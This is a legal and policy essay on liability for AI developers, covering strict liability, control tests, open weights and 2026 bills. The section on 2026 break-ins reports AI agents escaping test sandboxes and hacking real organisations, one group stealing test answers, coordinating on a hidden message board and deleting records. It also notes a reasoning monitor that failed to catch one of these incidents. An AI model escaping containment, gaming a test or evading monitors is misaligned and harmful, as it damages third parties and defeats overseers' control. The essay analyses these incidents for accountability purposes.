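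Weil accepts that some problems need tools other than liability. A developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe for the resulting harm. Liability also cannot cover some effects of publishing a model's weights. In Weil's example, Chinese developers learn from a model Meta has published, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

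The disagreement is narrower over review than over safety rules in general. Weil's point that regulators lack knowledge is a strong argument against requiring a particular filter, but a weaker one against requiring developers to look for hazards and record a decision. Weil also claims that a liable developer would take worthwhile precautions anyway, but that isn't true of a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe.

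Weil would address overconfidence by requiring insurance before deployment, an approach Weil calls "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. Under both proposals, then, outsiders could examine a dangerous model before release. The remaining dispute is largely about whether the examiner should be a public authority or an insurer that would lose money if the model caused harm.

### What the law required in December 2026

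The EU AI Act already requires some review. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These providers must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But they do not need the Commission's approval before release, and the Act generally exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market.

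California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

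Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026, SB 315, that does, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes this requirement as the bill's main difference from those states' laws.

The strictest federal proposal for testing is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, weights or training data on request, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. The bill bars developers from deploying a system unless they have met these duties, but it does not require a good test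 result. A developer could apparently still release an agent that did badly, though if sued it would have to explain the government's test result in court.

The FRONTIER Act would not require official approval either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweigh the risks, despite their strong incentive to release it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The licensed reviewers would report at least every six months, whether or not a release was due, so a developer could release a new model between reports.

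In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill from the same month that would create a duty of care and a power to block releases, and would override state AI laws.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September, while House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible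 Approach*, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules, partly because anything stricter would have to survive a presidential veto.

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to set minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model in January before the auditor had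 examined anything.

### What should a good review be worth in court?

A legislature that orders reviews must also decide how they affect a developer's liability. The mildest option is to treat a review as evidence of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts generally treat compliance with regulations this way in negligence cases. Breaking a rule counts heavily against a company, but following it does not guarantee a win. Under strict liability, evidence of care would matter only when a court considers punitive damages or divides the loss between the developer and a clinic.

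A legislature could instead make a satisfactory review a condition of compulsory insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would then have to compensate the victims. The FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewers would have less at stake. The government could revoke their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, since few auditors would risk bankruptcy over another company's model, but it means that somebody else has to pay if a reviewer is careless.

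A complete defence would change much more. Suppose a statute makes a developer strictly liable unless it carried out an adequate review. After the booking agent breaks into another clinic's system, the developer produces its review. The other clinic's expert testifies that the testers should have tried more tempting tasks or continued for another month. The court must then decide how much testing was enough, the kind of question strict liability was meant to avoid.

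The result would be close to negligence with the burden of proof on the developer. For a hosted model, it might be weaker than negligence. Unless the statute also required care after release, a developer that tested its agent well in January and ignored complaints about it in June could rely on the January review to escape liability, even though it had the power to stop the agent.

A complete defence would also leave victims with the risk that remains after a good review. In the earlier $200 million example, a thorough review cut the chance of disaster from 4% to 1%, leaving $2 million of expected harm. If a further safeguard cost $1 million and cut the chance to 0.25%, it would prevent another $1.5 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that could pay damages in full would add it. A developer with a complete defence would owe no damages either way, so it would have no legal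 reason to add the safeguard or to run fewer agents.

An agency could spare courts arguments about testing by approving each review in advance. The developer would know whether its review was sufficient, but the agency would be deciding how much care was enough, and victims would still bear the remaining risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that shielding developers from liability if they follow certain rules might help balance innovation with safety, but they worry that it could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

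The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil liability for their products' errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use those products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model's testing, its limits and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep them up to date. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would not set a minimum standard for the tests, so a developer might have to do little in exchange for immunity.

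Suppose a hosted model gives a doctor a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the developer has published the required documents, the patient can sue only the doctor. If the doctor used the model carefully, the patient may recover nothing, even though the developer could have corrected the model for every doctor at once. The bill rests on the assumption that a professional can judge the model's answers. That is reasonable when the doctor can check a diagnosis against a scan, but much less so when the diagnosis depends on a pattern that no doctor can see.

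Legislators could instead keep strict liability and penalise developers that skip the review. A developer that released an agent without one might owe a fine even if nobody was hurt, and punitive damages if somebody was. A developer that did the review would still pay compensation, so it would still have reason to fix what the reviewers missed. Shavell's 1984 article supports keeping liability, because a company that could escape it by meeting a regulation would have no reason to take worthwhile precautions beyond what the regulation required.

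## Would a control test reward developers for giving up control?

Under a control test, a developer is strictly liable only while it holds a power that could have made the harm rarer. It could escape strict liability by giving up that power, whether by publishing the model's weights, leaving customers to run the model, or no longer tracking how people use it. The model would be no safer, and strict liability could no longer keep the developer looking for better safeguards. A stranger harmed by the model might find that nobody had to pay.

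Developers of the most dangerous models would be the most tempted to give up control, because they have the most liability to escape. An agent that can shut down hospitals exposes its developer to far more liability than a spelling checker, which carries almost none.

### What a developer could save

In the $200 million example, a strictly liable developer that hosts its model and reviews it thoroughly expects to pay $5 million. If publishing the weights ends its liability, the developer can publish without a review and expect to pay nothing. The public then bears an expected loss of $8 million, so the developer saves $5 million while the total expected cost rises from $5 million to $8 million.

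The table shows how the developer's expected cost changes if the law adds liability for the release itself.

| Developer's choice | Control test alone | With negligence liability for release | With strict liability for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host, with review | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Host, without review | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Publish weights, with review | $3 million | $3 million | $5 million |
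| Publish weights, without review | $0 | $8 million | $8 million |

In the negligence column, courts are assumed to be able to recognise a proper review and to require nothing more. Negligence liability gives the developer enough reason to do the review, but publishing still costs the developer $2 million less than hosting because the public bears the remaining risk. Only strict liability for release removes that cost advantage.

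These figures are also based on equal revenue from hosting and publishing. Hosting often earns more, because the developer can charge for each use. If it earns over $5 million more, the developer will host even under a control test alone. Customers may also prefer a model that somebody can stop. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents will win customers from competitors. That is plausible when the agents could harm the customers themselves, but less so when they could harm strangers. Some companies instead profit from giving a model away, for instance because this increases demand for their chips or cloud services.

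The table also favors publication by assuming that the review's fixes survive. If users removed enough safeguards to raise the risk after a reviewed release from 1% to 3%, a strictly liable publisher would expect to pay $9 million with the review and $8 million without it, so hosting would be much cheaper than publishing. Under negligence, a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights was reasonable at all.

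### Existing law already favours publication

A control test would add to an advantage that open-weight developers already have. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that these developers can argue they had no power over later uses, and that nobody could build permanent safeguards into something designed for others to modify. Their licences also almost always disclaim liability, though a disclaimer does not bind someone who never accepted the licence. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible kind of openness may carry the least legal risk.

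Ramakrishnan adds that a victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the attacker ran a private copy, since a hosted model leaves logs. This difficulty rewards riskier releases under any liability rule. But under negligence, a developer that chooses a riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability lacks this deterrent. That is true only if strict liability replaces negligence, and a legislature can keep both, as the ARCH Act would.

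A cloud company that runs the published model could be strictly liable under the same test. Suppose 60% of the expected harm in the example would come through one such company. Without a review, the company would expect to pay $4.8 million for harm. With a review, it would expect to pay $4.2 million, made up of $3 million for the review and $1.2 million for harm, so it would do the review that the developer skipped. If ten companies shared the business, though, each might wait for another to pay for the review. The other 40% of the harm would come from private copies, and people who deliberately misuse the model would probably switch to those.

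### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

A contract with a customer does not end a developer's liability to strangers. *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1964 California decision quoted in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, held that a contractual limit on a seller's liability was "immaterial" to its strict liability in tort. But the developer can pay the victim and then demand the money from its customer. According to the Future of Life Institute's findings in the ARCH Act, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies that have limited ability to test the models or add safeguards.

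How much a developer gains from a reimbursement clause depends on what its customers can pay. Suppose a clinic with $1 million in assets agrees to such a clause. If the agent causes a $40,000 loss, the clinic pays all of it, and the developer has little reason to prevent the next one. If the agent causes a $200 million disaster, the developer still has to pay at least $199 million. Reimbursement clauses therefore weaken strict liability mainly for small, frequent harms. A clinic that understood the risk would demand a lower price in return, but few clinics can estimate how often an agent will cause a loss.

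The simplest repair is to void these clauses, as the ARCH Act would. The bill would also override contract terms that require arbitration, limit liability or choose the court in advance. But a complete ban goes too far when the customer caused the harm, for example by giving an agent an unnecessary permission to delete records. A narrower rule would let the developer recover only the customer's share.

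The ban would have little effect on open-weight developers, since a company that gives its weights away usually has no customer to reimburse it. But a cloud company that wanted to host a new open model might offer to cover the developer's liability if the developer released it. The ARCH Act would generally void that promise, even though the cloud company could monitor the model better than the developer could.

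A developer could also install its model on a customer's computers and declare in the contract that the customer is the operator. A court should ask who can actually change or stop the model. The developer has kept control if it can still send updates that the customer has to accept. Otherwise, it has in effect released the weights to one customer.

### Choosing not to know

A developer that never reads its logs still has significant control because it has the power to read them. Deleting the logs may help it more, by making harm harder to trace. Suppose victims could trace all the harm with logs but only 40% without them. A developer that deletes its logs and skips the review expects to pay 40% of $8 million, or $3.2 million, compared with $3.8 million if it does the review. Deleting the logs therefore saves it $1.8 million compared with careful hosting, and means it no longer saves money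 by doing the review.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a maker more incentive to avoid evidence that its product can cause harm, because that evidence becomes more expensive for it. Courts could respond by presuming that the model caused the harm if the developer deleted logs it could easily have kept. The presumption would need an exception for developers with a good reason to delete logs, such as a hospital's demand for privacy. It would not affect open-weight developers, who have no such logs to delete.

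### Have companies given up control to avoid liability?

No American developer has yet faced strict liability based on its control of a model, so nobody can observe how developers would respond. Publishing a model already carries less legal risk than hosting it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still host their most capable models. They apparently care more about revenue and security than about that risk now, but a larger liability could change that.

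Early internet law contains a close parallel. In 1991 a federal court declined to hold the online service CompuServe liable for a defamatory publication it had carried without reviewing. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by moderating less. Congress removed that incentive in February 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services whether or not they moderate. This shows that legislators took the problem seriously, but they acted too quickly for anyone to learn how many services would have stopped moderating.

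Franchising law creates a similar incentive. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), California's Supreme Court held that Domino's was not vicariously liable for alleged harassment at a franchised restaurant, because it did not control how the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined staff. A franchisor that wants to avoid such claims has a reason to leave those decisions to franchisees, even if it could prevent harassment by training managers. The ruling does not show how often franchisors do this.

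The best measurements come from pollution. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site if the parent had "actual control" of the subsidiary or the "ability to control" it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions that already had a narrow rule. Over the next five years, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% more at plants where the law changed. Those plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, although their output did not change noticeably.

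The increase was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries. That is what one would expect if the ruling caused it, because a parent's liability matters most when its subsidiary cannot pay. The study did not measure whether parents withdrew from running their plants, so it doesn't show that companies give up control to escape liability. It does suggest that companies are more careful under a rule based on the ability to control than under one that counts only direct operation, which supports counting a developer's unused powers.

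Companies can also restructure, as Allied Chemical did when it passed its Kepone production to a small firm. Ringleb and Wiggins, cited by Akey and Appel, argue that the risk of large liabilities encourages companies to split off parts of their business. A study summarised by the Strategic Management Society found that each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Companies in dirtier industries may have more layers, so the study is weaker evidence than the *Bestfoods* comparison.

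### What open-weight models offer

Supporters of open-weight models may welcome a rule that encourages publication. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations argued that these models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and a business that depends on a model need not worry that the developer will withdraw it or raise the price.

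Slater complains that many safety proposals assume that one company makes a product, distributes it and can govern what happens afterwards. A control test at least avoids that mistake. *Responsibility follows control*, a defence of open-weight models, would divide responsibility in a similar way. Developers would be responsible for training and release, companies that build products would be responsible for permissions and deployment, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

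Some scholars oppose special treatment for open-source developers. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that their supposed immunity resembles the discredited idea that charities should not have to pay for the harm they cause. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same standards as proprietary ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. These arguments show that giving a model away does not excuse carelessness, but they do not settle whether a careful publisher should pay for harm that strangers cause with its model.

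### Counting control that a developer could have kept

The most direct fix is to treat a developer as still holding any power it could have kept. This works well for a hosted model. If a developer removes its own ability to suspend accounts, a court can ignore the removal, and the developer can restore the ability to avoid being judged on a power it lacks.

If courts applied the same rule to published weights, the control test would no longer exclude any developer, because every open-weight developer could have hosted its model instead. A university laboratory that published a model, for example, would count as controlling thousands of copies it has never seen. A court could limit the rule to developers that gave up control to escape liability, but most companies could point to some other motive, such as attracting outside programmers. The rule should therefore cover only powers that a developer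 could have kept without changing the basic form of release.

### Treating release as the last exercise of control

Another repair would apply strict liability to the consequences of the decision to publish, because the developer had complete control when it made that decision. Developers could then no longer escape strict liability by publishing. The defender's division of responsibility in *Responsibility follows control* partly supports this repair, since it makes developers answerable for release.

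Strict liability could cost open-weight developers a lot because others receive most of the benefit of publication. Suppose publishing the model in the example, rather than hosting it, would give hospitals and researchers an extra $20 million of value but earn the developer nothing extra. It would also raise the total cost of harm and precautions from $5 million to $8 million. Society would gain $17 million from publication, but a strictly liable developer would lose $3 million, so it would keep the weights private. Nobel and colleagues warn that individuals and small teams cannot afford litigation, so broad liability could strengthen the largest companies.

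Strict liability for release is also a weak deterrent to disasters that the developer could not pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion has no reason to prefer a release that risks a $1 trillion disaster to one that is equally likely to cause a $5 trillion disaster.

The First Amendment may also limit this repair. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, a developer could challenge a law that made it liable for publishing them.

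The drawbacks of strict liability for release are easiest to justify for models that could cause a catastrophe, because that is where it matters most that developers can't avoid strict liability by giving up control. Developers of ordinary open-weight models would still be liable for releasing them negligently, and the public would bear the risk that remains after reasonable care in return for the benefits of openness.

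### Ending liability after a fixed period

A time limit, such as the ARCH Act's five years for released weights, would make publishers' costs more predictable but weaken their incentive to be careful. If the risk in the example were spread evenly over ten years, a five-year limit would halve the developer's liability. The developer would then expect to pay $4 million with or without the review, so it would have no financial reason to do one. Hosting with a review would still cost $5 million over the full ten years.

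Much of the danger may come early. A model that is unusually good at hacking may be ordinary five years later, when attackers could use a newer one and defenders have repaired the flaws it could find. A limit would also make pricing easier for insurers. They would still wait a long time for the last claims, because the ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury, or should have discovered it.

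### The AI Kill Switch Act

The remaining fix is to forbid developers from giving up certain powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would do this for the largest AI companies. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require them to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use these powers. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

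The duty would stop a hosting company from disabling its off switch to weaken a lawsuit. But the bill gives victims no right to damages, so it could only supplement liability. The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

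The bill covers a company only if the company runs a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. A developer could therefore apparently still escape coverage by only publishing a model's weights, while a cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model would be covered. In an August interview republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), Lieu argued for urgency on the grounds that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies.

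The department could change this, since it would have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available. But if it required publishers to be able to shut down every copy, they could comply only by not publishing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, raised the same problem because, as Nobel and colleagues point out, open-weight frontier models could not have met its continuing safety duties. A shutdown requirement would eliminate the incentive to escape liability by publishing, but also the competition, research and independence that make publication valuable.

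## What the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show

In the summer of 2026, several leading developers found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The developers were running the models themselves, so they still had all the powers that count under a control test. These incidents show how the control test would apply to real events and whether its results would differ from those of the rival rules.

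### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems and carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that its own AI agents were responsible. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the agents' models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable".

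OpenAI had been testing the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and went to Hugging Face for the answers to their test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. This was apparently the same board that OpenAI's staff had once wiped without knowing it existed.

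According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In late July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also breached several other public services. In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

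The known theft at Hugging Face was fairly harmless, since the agents took only test answers, but the company still had to deal with the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

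Isolation was the main safeguard, and Porcaro describes the test as having few others. Reviewers who looked only for known flaws would have missed the one the agents used, but good reviewers would also have asked how soon somebody would notice an escape. Fortune reported that OpenAI promised a thorough review after the break-in, with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee.

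### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

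In each test, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had connected these environments to the real internet.

| Model | What it did outside the test | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|
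| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | No; it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and user data from a real company, and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | No; its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated |
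| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

The models had been through safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring it puts around its public models, because it wanted to measure what they could do. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would probably have had time to intervene.

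In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, in which it admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but it had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

Anthropic also revised its explanation in the assessment. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued its attack in most replays.

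Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

### Had the developers lost control?

OpenAI lacked behavioural control of its agents but kept operational control throughout. It could have run fewer agents, watched them more closely or ended the test, and any of these would have made a break-in less likely. Its control was therefore significant under the standard set out earlier.

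OpenAI could rightly object that an off switch is of no practical use to somebody who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Laws such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act have the same weakness if they require a means of stopping agents without enough monitoring to show when to use it. But a developer can decide before a test begins to monitor its agents. If it chooses not to, it still has significant control, as does a developer that never reads its logs.

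Anthropic's later experiments suggest that monitoring would have helped. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Another type of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. A developer therefore can't rely on every monitor, but it can have significant control without being certain of stopping every incident.

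Anthropic shared control with Irregular, which could also have checked the connections. Under the test, this would affect who finally pays but not the victims' claims against Anthropic. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement would not stop it from asking Irregular to contribute to any compensation.

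### Four rules, two break-ins

The table compares how a victim would probably fare under each rule in two of the cases, the OpenAI break-in and the Mythos 5 incident. The control row assumes a new statute that covers financial loss, while the other three rows apply current American law.

| Trigger for liability | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude Mythos 5 at the security company |
|---|---|---|
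| Significant control | Developer pays | Developer pays, and may recover a share from Irregular |
| Abnormal danger | Probably fails, because nobody suffered physical harm | Fails for the same reason, and because ordinary care would have prevented it |
| Product defect | Probably fails, because OpenAI had not supplied the agents to anyone | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Negligence | Strong evidence of carelessness, but doubtful recovery for financial loss | Much the same |

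The two cases differ most under the danger rule. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That makes its case resemble the leaking tank car in *Indiana Harbor Belt*, where Judge Posner thought ordinary care would have been enough to prevent the leak.

Hugging Face would have a better argument. OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw, so even careful isolation might have failed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some AI safety experts thought the attack showed OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Running hundreds of such agents in a hacking test is also far from common usage. To defend itself, OpenAI would have to argue that better monitoring could have prevented the break-in, and that argument would help anyone suing it for negligence.

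Negligence fits both cases well. A company that tests an agent's ability to hack can foresee that the agent might hack the wrong target. Anthropic described its incidents as a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot, and OpenAI would have to explain why it took nearly a week to notice. Anthropic could reply that it had hired a specialist to build the environments, but that would not fully explain why it did not check or monitor them itself.

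The victims' main difficulty under negligence is that investigating an intrusion causes mostly financial loss, which American courts seldom compensate on its own. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted might do somewhat better if a court treated the deletion as property damage. To close this gap, Ramakrishnan proposed a duty not to release agents that commit serious wrongs, but the duty would have to cover tests as well as releases.

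Hugging Face would also recover nothing under a strict liability statute that covered only physical harm, however much control OpenAI had. If courts extended negligence to financial loss, Hugging Face would probably win without strict liability. In both cases, the type of loss the law covers matters more than whether the victim has to prove fault.

The choice between strict liability and negligence would matter more if the developer had been careful. Suppose OpenAI had asked experts to review the test environment and had watched the agents live, but the agents escaped within minutes through an unknown flaw and shut down a hospital's emergency department. If a patient died, the family would probably lose a negligence claim but would win under a control test, and perhaps under section 20. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne says that companies must consider whether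 negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

Anthropic's experiments give some reason to think such a case could happen. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single root cause and warns that models may behave differently in the real world. But if the real-world rate is anywhere near 30%, developers will depend heavily on containment, which can fail even when they are careful.

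### When the safety test causes the harm

All these break-ins happened during evaluations, and Anthropic regularly runs its hacking tests before a release. Strict liability is supposed to encourage developers to study risks before release, but it would also make this testing more expensive.

Suppose a hacking test has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million break-in, for an expected loss of $1 million. Checking that the test is isolated and watching it live would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 0.2%. A strictly liable developer would pay for these precautions, because its expected cost, including the precautions, would fall from $1 million to $300,000.

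The developer would probably still run the test. In the earlier $200 million example, a thorough review cost $3 million and reduced expected harm by $6 million. Adding this hacking test would raise the review's cost to $3.3 million, which is still much less than the review would save a developer that hosts the model and pays for all the harm.

The result changes if the developer plans to publish the weights and strict liability depends only on control. The developer would then be strictly liable for an accident during testing, when it controls the model, but not for harm after release. The review would cost it $3.3 million without reducing its liability, so it would have a financial reason to publish without testing. A legislature that makes developers strictly liable for testing accidents therefore has another reason to make them liable for harm after release, or to require the tests.

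Exempting safety tests from strict liability would avoid this problem, but it would leave strangers to bear the cost of accidents that only the developer could have prevented. It might also encourage developers to describe ordinary internal work as testing.

Strict liability could also discourage developers from searching for past break-ins. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, while gathering records for METR. If it had been strictly liable, each incident it found could have led to a claim from a victim who had not known about the break-in. Strict liability would therefore work better with a duty to search for such incidents and report them.

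### The Senate hearing and the Hawley–Murphy bill

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley said an agent's makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to attend.

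Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws written for people can be hard to apply to agents because the laws require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make AI developers and deployers strictly liable, but only for serious physical injury or death from AI-related cyber incidents, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. None of the known harm at Hugging Face or in Anthropic's four incidents would qualify. For other losses, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

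The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The bill requires fault, so this would not be strict liability.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the bill's terms. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. This is close to ordinary negligence, although Hawley had spoken of "reckless" design. The bill sets a higher bar for holding operators liable, based on recklessness. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

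OpenAI and Anthropic were testing whether their agents could hack, so they could hardly deny knowing that the agents might be able to. A case against either company would probably depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would therefore help the victims mainly by giving them a claim suited to hacking, and they would probably still have to prove carelessness. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Hawley's view that AI developers should face product liability standards, but the bill's reported terms do not mention a defect.

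### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hugging Face was a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's test.

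Unlike the Senate bill, the draft would impose strict liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that its isolation met industry standards, and Anthropic could not rely on having hired a specialist.

This rule would be stricter than a control test if it also covered developers that had published a model's weights and no longer ran the agent. If it covered only developers running the agent, it would give much the same results as a control test in the 2026 cases.

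### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

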